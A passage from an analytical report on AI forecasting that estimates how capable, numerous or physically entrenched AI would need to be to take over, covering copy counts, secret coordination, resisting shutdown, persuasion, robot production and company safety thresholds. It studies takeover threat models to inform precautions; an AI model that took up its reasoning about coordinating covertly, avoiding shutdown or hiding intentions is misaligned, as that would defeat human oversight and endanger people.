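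Loss at OpenAI began to fall much faster in 2026, but two broad indices of AI capability didn't break from their trends at the same time. METR researchers have hypothesized that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They proposed this in a note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its main reports. Given the mismatch, a growth model can't simply use the seven times faster progress in loss as its estimate of how fast AI's research ability is improving.

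The evidence from Anthropic has a similar rival explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's capability index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic may just have adopted the same kind of training later.

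This would be a serious problem for Lifland and colleagues' new forecasts, which depend heavily on METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. A single improvement in training would raise the rate of progress once, while a strong feedback loop would keep raising it. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's scores have risen in a roughly straight line since the change, though there are too few scores to rule out a curve. Both explanations may also be partly right, since models that reason better are more useful for research.

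The data don't show how much computation OpenAI used to train each model, which matters in particular for forecasting a software intelligence explosion. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against that computation. If the recent models used far more of it, the faster fall in losses could come mostly from chips, which would be in short supply during an explosion. If they used about the same amount as their predecessors, OpenAI's software has improved much faster than before, and estimates of *r* should probably rise.

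## What AI would need in order to take over

How much the growth models matter for forecasting a takeover depends on how capable AI would have to be to carry one out. If it had to be far more capable than any person, the time between remote work automation and a possible takeover would depend mostly on how fast automated research progresses. If millions of AI systems about as good as skilled people were enough, there might be almost no gap. If AI first had to run much of the world's industry or weapons, people might have years to respond even after a software intelligence explosion.

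The step to a possible takeover is the least measured in the sequence. Researchers can't test whether a million copies of an AI could defeat a government the way they can test whether it can fix a program. The evidence consists of arguments, comparisons with human conflicts, and rough estimates of how many copies a company could run.

### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then a colleague of Cotra's at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs might be able to take over if there were enough of them, even if they weren't superintelligent. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had mostly imagined a superintelligence that could out-plan people and invent technology they couldn't match. Karnofsky instead assumed an AI that could do roughly what a person working remotely at a computer can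 do, which is almost exactly the milestone of remote work automation.

His argument rests on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The company that trained the AI could use the same amount of computation to run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, which could quickly bring their number into the billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

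If Karnofsky is right, the gap between remote work automation and a possible takeover could be very short, but probably not zero. The AI copies would start with one company's chips and gather resources from there. They might be able to attempt a takeover on the first day but have a realistic chance of success only later. He doesn't estimate how long this would take.

Cotra's essay from the same year seems at first to support him. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, told the story of an invented company, Magma, and its model, Alex. She argued that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold:

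- AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat humanity.
- Companies can get AI that does frontier research on its own by scaling up training on human feedback across many kinds of tasks.
- Companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

But Cotra was mainly explaining why Alex would try to take over. Her first assumption is that Magma keeps developing its models past the point where they could defeat everyone, so the essay isn't independent evidence that AI able to do research could also win a conflict.

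In Cotra's scenario, many copies of an AI called Alex work on research after its training ends and before they seize control. They produce decades' worth of innovation in months, and people gradually lose track of what they are doing. This suggests a gap of months to a few years between the end of training and a takeover. However, Cotra chose a faster takeoff than she expected because it made the story simpler to tell.

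### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's 300 million copies are of a model that nobody had trained. Davidson made a similar count for GPT-4 in Planned Obsolescence in 2023. He started from an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If it lasted four months, the chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. He estimated that GPT-4 needs about 10¹² operations to produce each token:

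3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² = 3 million tokens a second

3 million ÷ 10 = 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second

He chose ten tokens a second because he defines expert-level AI as AI that does a tenth of a second of an expert's thinking with each token. The chips don't have enough memory for 300,000 separate copies of the model, but each stored copy can work on many tasks at once, so the 300,000 "copies" are tasks in progress.

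The larger a model is, the more copies of it a company can run on the chips needed to train it. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much data, takes 100 times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run, so the company can run ten times as many copies. Davidson assumed two such steps between GPT-4 and GPT-6, which gives 30 million copies. If each were as good as an average OpenAI researcher, the company's research staff would grow from hundreds to tens of millions.

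Karnofsky's number is so large partly because he assumed a training run more than 30,000 times the size of GPT-4's. If companies reach human-level AI with much less computation, they will probably have fewer chips at that point, so they could run fewer copies of the AI. An early arrival would therefore weaken the argument from numbers, even if it meant AI research was going unusually fast.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had far more computing power than Davidson had assumed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed per H100 given in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, that is about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations a second, over a thousand times Davidson's figure.

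Real workloads reach only part of this speed, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes 5% to 30% of it. The paper also puts GPT-5's usage on METR's software tasks at 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. That is 28 to 278 tokens for each second of human work, so the pace of ten tokens a second may be too low. The table applies these corrections to Davidson's method, then adds two estimates that Epoch AI made in October 2025, when OpenAI had fewer chips.

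| Calculation | Copies or workers |
|---|---|
| Davidson's count for GPT-4 | 300,000 |
| Davidson's method with OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, at full speed | 345 million |
| Same, at 5% to 30% of full speed | 17 to 100 million |
| Same, with 28 to 278 tokens a second for each copy | 0.6 to 37 million |
| Epoch AI's estimate of human-equivalent workers | 7 million (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million) |
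| OpenAI's computation for running models, divided by that of a human brain | About 100,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate of seven million covers only the tasks that AI could already do. The rows based on the chips of late 2025 assume that OpenAI uses all of those chips to run copies, although in practice it needs about half for research and training. The figures in these rows would roughly triple by the end of 2026 if the company's computing power grew in line with its planned spending.

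Counting chips worldwide gives larger numbers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second from a leading open model. That would be enough for 50 million to 2 billion copies at Davidson's pace. The low figure is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input and the high one for requests with 8,000. Agents that keep track of a long project need a lot of input, so the low end is probably the better guide to a takeover attempt.

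On these figures, human-level AI wouldn't outnumber people when it first arrived. Seven million AI workers would be about 0.14% of the world's working-age population. If their number grew 3.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size, they would reach Karnofsky's 300 million in about three years and match the working-age population in a little over five. Capacity for running AI agents has recently grown faster, by 4.6 times in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which would cut the three years to two and a half. AI that improved its own efficiency could shorten the wait further. But if takeover requires a population comparable to humanity's, and remote work automation comes within the next few years, the argument from numbers implies a gap of years between automation and takeover.

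### Coordination and the off switch

Having many copies of an AI makes a takeover easier only if the copies act together. Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and leaves why they would do so for later. This lets him focus on whether they could succeed, but it also assumes one of the abilities they would need, which is coordinating in secret. Suppose 10,000 copies know of a plan, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of giving it away. The chance that none of them does is about 37%. With a million copies, it is practically zero.

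Copies of the same model probably wouldn't fail independently. If one copy would keep a takeover plan secret in a given situation, nearly all of them would. Copies might also predict each other quite well, which would give them an advantage over people planning a coup, who have to recruit others whose loyalty they can't be sure of. But developers who catch one copy learn something about all the others.

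Shutdown seems a more serious obstacle. People own, power and repair the machines that the copies would run on. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A small number of executives, or governments able to compel them, could in principle switch off most of the copies. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. By Davidson's count, the record holder of June 2025 could already have run between 3 million and 18 million copies, so turning off a single site could remove millions of them.

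Karnofsky accepts that the off switch would make things harder for the AI, but he thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find some way to secure itself against shutdown. He calls his account of how it would do this "necessarily speculative", and it is the weakest step in his argument. It's easier to believe if people don't realise anything is wrong. Karnofsky points out that in revolutions people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win, so there may be little warning.

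If people would notice in time, the gap would last as long as human-level copies took to reduce their dependence on human-run data centres. Cotra and Lee discuss when AI could do without people entirely, but Cotra thinks weaker milestones may be more relevant to policy. One could be based on how many people a given population of AI systems needs to sustain it, and whether those people must be experts or could just follow the AI's directions.

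### A short wait for superhuman AI

The counts better support a different view, in which a takeover requires AI well beyond human ability but automated researchers soon produce it. Seven million workers may be few compared with humanity, but they far outnumber the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000 in total, including people who don't do research. AI labour could far exceed that of human AI researchers years before it could rival that of the whole human workforce.

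In 2023 Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from expert level at AI research to being able to "easily overthrow humanity" in less than a year. He was replying to Alexander, who had suggested that readers imagine AI at the level of a human genius in the 2030s and AI that could kill everyone in the 2040s. Both expected continuous progress, but Davidson thought that millions of automated researchers would make it much faster. Since AI would have a realistic chance of taking over before it could do so easily, his estimate implies that takeover capability would come even sooner.

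The gap between remote work automation and takeover capability depends on when AI masters the rest of remote work. If AI masters it at the same time as research, takeover capability follows less than a year later. If AI masters research first, remote work automation comes sometime during that year, and the gap might be a few months or even negative. Greenblatt's two medians are half a year apart, which fits this view well.

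Superhuman AI would also find it easier to coordinate and to avoid being shut down, because it would need fewer copies, make fewer mistakes and have longer to think. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its computing power. If a government took a week to agree on a response, each copy could do nearly a year's worth of thinking in that time.

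The main reason to doubt this view is that it depends on research speeding up as much as Davidson expected. If a shortage of chips or good ideas slows research, the same threshold implies a much longer gap. Alexander's median estimate for the time from AGI to clearly superhuman AI is four years, with a 25% chance of more than ten.

Thinking also doesn't replace experience with the physical world. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that technological progress depends partly on tinkering, in which many people have to work with one generation of technology before anyone has the insights needed for the next. If each generation takes over a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can produce a century of progress in a year. But he notes that progress is already many orders of magnitude faster than it was in 4000 BC, so a large further increase must be possible in theory. This objection matters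 more if a takeover would require several generations of new technology than if existing technology would be enough.

### Control of industry and weapons

AI might also need a strong position in the physical world before it could take over. The clearest example is supremacy in AI production, the strictest milestone Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence. She thinks a takeover would be trivial by that point.

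However, AI would have a realistic chance of taking over some time before doing so became trivial, so it is better to treat supremacy in production as an upper bound on when AI could take over. AI that ran half of a country's logistics and some of its weapons might already have a reasonable chance of success, particularly if it was also a better strategist than any human general.

If takeover requires this kind of control, the gap is at least as long as it takes to deploy AI widely. Cotra's medians for parity in research and parity in production were about two and a half years apart. Alexander's median for the diffusion gap is ten years, and Lee would expect the physical side to take decades.

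Karnofsky's argument also relies on wide deployment more than it may seem to. He expects people to build AI into the whole economy because it's profitable, possibly giving it direct control of many robots and weapons. He thinks a world that used only a small part of its computing power for human-level AI could be even more dangerous in many ways, because an AI that escaped would have little competition for the remaining chips. But that AI would start out almost alone, in a world whose companies and armies didn't depend on it. Karnofsky thinks computer security is poor enough that it could grow anyway. Someone who doubts this would expect takeover capability to arrive later, closer to when AI is in wide use.

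People also have more choice about giving AI control of dangerous systems than about the other requirements. A company can unexpectedly develop a more capable AI, but governments have to decide to put AI in charge of weapons. Alexander expects them to do so slowly, starting with small subsystems and fixing errors before going further. He thinks superintelligence could plausibly exist in a laboratory before AI controls many dangerous systems. The question would then be whether that superintelligence could gain control of them.

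Alexander suggests that superhuman persuasion might come first. AI that could convince people not to stop it might not need robots, weapons or wide deployment to take over. It could become that persuasive before it could do every accountant's job, so a takeover could come before remote work is fully automated, making the gap between the two negative.

It is hard to know how much persuasion can achieve. Even very gifted human persuaders usually fail to convince people who distrust them and hear the opposite from others. But AI would only have to convince enough people to prevent an organised response, and those who made money from it might need little convincing. Persuasion of this kind is also more relevant to the point of no return than to takeover capability. If people decide not to shut an AI down, it gains time, but it may still depend on them for electricity and repairs and be unable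 to seize control at once.

### Defenders with AI of their own

If other companies and governments also had capable AI, people would have help against hostile AI. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about new military technology. He thinks it fails if AI systems everywhere have goals that conflict with people's and are willing to cooperate with each other. In that case, the defenders' own AI would join the hostile AI, and the outcome would depend on how the resources of all AI systems compared with those of people.

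The objection's strength depends on whether AI systems from different developers would cooperate. If a common training method caused the problem, as in Cotra's story, many of them might have similar faults. But two systems that want power may not want each other to have it. Alexander suggests that people could exploit this by offering one AI a place in the future in return for honest help against another.

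Defenders would probably have enough chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. But the models defenders could run on those chips might not be good enough. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best openly available model was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Defenders might cope with that delay at today's pace of research, but if research became ten times faster for the leader alone, the leader would make nearly six years of progress at today's pace in seven months.

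Defensive AI is a stronger reason to expect a long gap between automated remote work and a possible takeover if the threat comes from many copies of a human-level AI than if one company suddenly produces a far more capable one. Rival companies near the frontier would be better able to defend against a takeover than users of open models, provided the companies could trust their own AI.

### The unprepared world and the real one

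All of these arguments apply most clearly to a world without special countermeasures, though such a world can still include security and safety work. The company in Cotra's scenario works hard to make its AI, Alex, behave well in daily use, and overlooks only the possibility of a takeover. Cotra assumed racing and minimal precautions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed those assumptions, although she did expect everyone to feel some pressure to race. Karnofsky likewise argued in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on Cold Takes, that disaster was likely by default "in the absence of specific countermeasures".

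None of these writers estimates how much later AI would be able to take over in the real world, where companies take some precautions. Alexander comes closest, but he estimates whether AI would want to eliminate people, not whether it could. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return would want this at the present level of safety effort, and a 50% chance if companies made only the effort that normal business incentives encourage.

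The best ways to lengthen the time between automated remote work and a possible takeover depend on what a takeover requires. If large numbers of copies of human-level AI are enough, companies need to have ways to monitor the copies and shut them down in place before remote work is automated. If takeover requires superhuman AI, slowing automated research would delay it. Davidson notes that companies could choose not to use AI to speed up AI progress. He thinks they are more likely to be cautious if they make specific, verifiable commitments in advance. If AI needs control of industry or weapons, governments could withhold that control, though they might be reluctant to do so while their rivals were automating.

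A failed takeover attempt might persuade people to take stronger measures. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the 11 September attacks or the start of the COVID-19 pandemic did. One reason is that an AI expecting a newer model to replace it soon would gain little by waiting, so it might attempt a takeover even with a small chance of success.

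A company's response to a failed takeover attempt would matter as much as the warning itself. In Cotra's story, the obvious response is to penalise the behaviour in training, but she thinks this would probably make the AI more patient and its intentions harder to detect. A company that did this and carried on could lose its best evidence of danger without gaining any time.

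## Adoption, factories and robots

If AI could take over only once it ran much of the world's industry or many of its weapons, the time between the automation of remote work and a takeover would depend on how quickly organisations adopted AI and how quickly factories built machines for it to operate. People have adopted AI at least as fast as they adopted personal computers, but so far they use it for only a small part of their work. Production of humanoid robots is growing very quickly from a tiny base, and few of those robots do useful work yet.

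### AI compared with the personal computer

Bick, Blandin and Deming, economists who survey Americans aged 18 to 64, found that generative AI spread as fast as the personal computer at work, and faster across all uses, when measured from each technology's first mass-market product. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported from the same research that 39.4% of people used AI two years after ChatGPT's launch, compared with 20% who used personal computers after three years.

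By May 2026, 62% of adults used AI and 45% of workers used it for their jobs, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The share of workers using it for their jobs had risen by 12 percentage points in 21 months. At that pace, half of workers would do so by early 2027, a little over four years after ChatGPT came out. Alexander estimates that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs.

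However, Alexander's diffusion gap ends when AI does half of knowledge-work jobs, not when half of workers use it for something. Bick and colleagues estimated that in late 2024, AI assisted only 1% to 5% of all work hours. The St. Louis Fed calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them.

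Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on the question asked. Until November 2025 the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it asked about any business function instead, about 18% said yes, as Tabarrok notes in *AI and Employment* (2026). With the new wording, the share reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If it keeps rising at that pace, half of US businesses will use AI in late 2029. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share is already 40.7%, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

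In the Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI hadn't changed how many people they employed, and the rest were split almost evenly between more and fewer. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. If they had expected AI to do nearly all remote work by then, and had planned to use it that way, they would surely have given much larger numbers. But they answered before most of the year's improvements in AI, and they may be no better than AI researchers at forecasting such improvements.

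### Could AI organise its own adoption?

Past adoption may be a poor guide because AI could do much of the work of adopting AI, as Alexander argues. In the St. Louis Fed's survey, people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users who do similar work, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. This suggests that adoption is slow partly because learning to use AI takes effort. An AI that could do a whole job from ordinary instructions would remove most of that effort.

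The same survey also points to obstacles that better AI wouldn't remove so easily. Based on their work, 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would be expected to use AI, but only 16.8% do. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably explain much of the shortfall. A more capable AI would make fewer errors, but legislators would still have to change the privacy rules, and someone would still have to be liable for the errors that remained.

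Firms can also be slow to change even when the law allows it. A reader of the 2023 dialogue said that AI could already do most of the identity and document checks in property sales, and asked whether any solicitors had replaced all their staff with it. The reader thought that employment law alone would delay the change by about six months in most countries, and that the whole change would take a decade, give or take five years. Managers and staff who don't want to lose their own jobs would have to carry it out.

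These delays probably matter less in the AI industry. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that AI companies and chipmakers like new technology, already automate what they can and face relatively little consumer regulation. If a supplier were slow, an AI company could buy it or build its own. AI use already varies between occupations, from 87.3% of computer and information research scientists to 10.4% of practical nurses. If a takeover required control of chip factories, power stations and military systems, the speed of adoption in the average office would be a misleading guide to how long that would take.

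### Narayanan's case for decades

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects adoption to take decades whatever AI companies build. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argued that there is no milestone companies can reach "in the lab that will suddenly put us all out of work". Developers first improve AI, then turn it into products, which some people adopt early. Organisations rebuild themselves around the technology only after that, and he thinks this stage is by far the slowest. He says it has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

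His main precedent is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, which didn't work well. Electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, so the large gains came from laying out factories around assembly lines. That took 40 years and required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers.

Narayanan also argues that AI speeds up only part of most jobs. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast. This helps explain why jobs haven't disappeared yet. But AI capable of automating remote work could also do the other two thirds, so the calculation wouldn't apply to it.

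Reliability raises a similar issue. An agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company could safely use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which would make it almost useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose dramatically over about two years of new models, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is a good reason to expect remote work to be automated later, but a weaker reason to expect a long delay afterwards. An AI that failed unpredictably couldn't do the jobs, so a forecaster who added time for unreliability both before and after automation would be counting it twice.

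That leaves regulation, the unwritten knowledge of professions, and the time organisations need to reorganise. Overcoming these obstacles could plausibly take decades if people manage the change at their usual pace. Narayanan accepts that his framework could fail if there is a break with the past, such as AI starting to improve itself. Even then, he doesn't think superintelligence would follow automatically, because some obstacles lie outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for instance, need clinical trials that often involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years.

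Narayanan's argument is about jobs and the economy, so it implies a long gap before a possible takeover only if a takeover requires wide deployment. If a system in one company's data centre could seize control, it could do so while nearly everyone still had a job. He would also like people to refuse some kinds of deployment. He thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be catastrophic for democracy and human dignity even if the AI is well behaved, and he expects preventing it to take hard political work.

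### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

The most detailed debate about the physical side is between Cotra, who thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and Lee, who thinks it couldn't plausibly happen in less than 20. They disagree first about why today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that the robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If she's right, an advance in AI could make existing robots useful almost at once.

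Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile with just enough force, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. People can also work for decades and heal when they cut a finger, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to make a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

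He also draws on his reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small robots made by Starship were delivering lunches along the pavements. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because of maintenance costs and low profits. The example shows that a working machine can take years to become common even when it needs no further technical breakthrough. However, this is only one product, and a robot that could replace most manual workers would be far more profitable.

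Tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but haven't written down, is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because individual workers know which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, since automating chip production would be very profitable. She adds that AI that learns quickly could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

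Lee questions how profitable it would be to replace the remaining staff in chip factories. The factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, so this might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to expand elsewhere. This seems a good answer for chip factories, but a weaker one further up the supply chain, where automation may be less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work, learning many tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and program.

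Lee expects people and robots to keep working together because it is usually cheaper. A simple robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task if a person puts a box of parts beside it. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs this way and keep someone for the rest. Output could then grow enormously while AI still depended on people.

Cotra and Lee largely agree about what evidence would change their minds. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots made and the progress of general-purpose robot software. If that software stagnated for a couple of years, she would move her date for the robot route later. She also wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count how many people it needs. Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. He would see a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if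 their hands were poor, because people could redesign other machines to have bigger knobs. If robotics advanced but humanoids stayed rare, he would conclude that people were still essential.

On shipment numbers alone, the evidence since then favours Cotra. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The total for nine months passed 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). But more than 60% of those shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Such sales give little evidence about cost or repairability, and don't show that the robots can replace workers.

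### How fast factories could build robots

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend much, because a very small number is easy to double. Four-legged robots, which already do inspection and security work, are a better guide. Factories made about 81,000 of them in 2025, and output doubled every ten months.

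They also looked at wars. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year once the country mobilised. In the most comparable cases, a sudden rise in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. However, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with wartime urgency and huge government spending.

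A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China with an unlimited budget, and more than two years in most Western countries. The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current world production of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year if none went to other uses. Hands as dexterous as those Tesla is developing could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

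Denain and Rivière consider a case in which demand surges at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making humanoid robots at a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 for that year, presumably because it doesn't assume such a surge.

Lee thinks self-sufficient AI would need between 100 million and a billion robots. If factories were making 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and output then doubled every year, they would have built another 100 million by the end of 2033 and a billion by early 2037. Those dates are about six and nine years after the surge in demand, which is somewhat faster than the 10 to 20 years Lee expects the process to take from the first good prototype. At a constant 10 million a year, the first 100 million would take until the end of 2040.

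Durability could change this a great deal, because in the long run the number of working robots is the yearly output multiplied by how many years each one lasts. At 10 million a year, robots that last ten years would build up to a workforce of 100 million. If they broke after a week and couldn't be repaired, there would never be more than about 190,000 working at once. So Lee's concern about repairs matters at least as much as how fast factories can build robots.

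### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that help to build more robots, and assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. If machines could do all the work of making more machines, their number could grow exponentially without being limited by human labour. Ten doublings multiply a stock by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so growing a thousandfold takes about ten doubling times.

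| Doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold | What might grow at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | Kokotajlo's guess for advanced self-copying machines |
| 6 months | 5 years | Humanoid production, on its recent trend |
| 10 months | 8 years 4 months | Production of four-legged robots, on its recent trend |
| 1 year | 10 years | Ordinary robots that mine, refine and build |

Factories made about 54,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026. Eleven doublings would bring that stock to about 110 million, past Lee's lower figure of 100 million. That would take 11 years if the stock doubled yearly, or 11 months if it doubled monthly.

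In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo roughly calculated that 1,000 tons of machines doubling every month would grow to about 4 million tons after a year and 16 billion after two. He had little confidence in the doubling time. Machines that worked like improved bacteria might double in hours, while ordinary robots might take almost a year. He based the slower figure on his impression that Tesla's factories produce roughly their own weight in cars each year. AI might also have to build the tools to make the tools for such machines, and each stage could take six months before the fast growth began.

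### Why robots might come before superhuman AI

Fast doubling probably requires AI that can invent new kinds of machines, so the speed of software progress affects when the physical milestones arrive. It can also change which milestones come first. Greenblatt thinks his physical milestone, parity in the AI supply chain and in war, could come before TED-AI if software progresses slowly, and after it if software progresses quickly.

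If the robots come first, Greenblatt expects TED-AI to follow fairly soon, because an economy full of robots would grow very quickly and could supply far more computing power. If TED-AI comes first, he thinks it would soon make up for the shortage of robots unless governments and companies coordinated to prevent it. He thinks TED-AI is more likely to arrive early, but that the physical milestone is more likely to have been reached by later dates. He warns that few people have seriously analysed such an industrial expansion and that his view could change considerably.

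If a takeover requires physical control, the shortage of robots therefore adds most to the gap between remote work automation and takeover when software progresses quickly. If software progresses slowly, AI might control enough factories and weapons to take over before it can do the last few percent of remote jobs, which would make the gap zero or negative.

### Seizing control and doing without people

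AI could seize control while people still did its physical work, if it had enough power over them. To do without people, it would need to repair and eventually replace every machine it depended on, find new raw materials as old sources ran out, and cope with events such as geomagnetic storms. So the dates Cotra and Lee give for self-sufficiency limit how early AI could kill everyone and survive, but not how early it could take control.

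The number of people AI still needs is probably the most useful measure between these two points. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She thinks that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could sustain an AI after a takeover. Lee doubts that the number could fall so far without much better robots, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. For example, someone would still have to be at a particular mine in Chile, or climb a telephone pole to replace a cable. An AI that needed tens of millions of people would have to keep much of the ordinary economy working and most of those people cooperative, which would give them more chances to resist.

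AI could put off some of its physical needs. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that it could at first make its own software more efficient and run more copies on existing chips. She also thinks an AI that attempted a takeover early would try to become less dependent on humans, so people could look for signs of that.

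## Assessments of present systems by companies and evaluators

AI companies and some outside evaluators can look for signs of danger in models that the public hasn't seen. In mid-2026, Anthropic and METR both judged the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low. METR's main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, which may not stay true for long. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its AI could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. If AI advanced quickly in all four fields, it would soon have most of what a takeover might require.

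### Thresholds for automated research

In their safety frameworks, the leading companies promise stronger precautions once their AI passes certain thresholds. The thresholds for AI R&D are the closest to the milestones forecasters use. The table gives OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds in the companies' 2025 wording.

| Company | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier | AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Replaced in 2026, before Anthropic had declared it reached |
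| Anthropic, since July 2026 | AI improves twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because AI is automating the research | Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" this |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant | OpenAI judged that GPT-5 fell short in August 2025 |
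| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | No announcement of AI that does research on its own by mid-November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | No known announcement by late November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Same |

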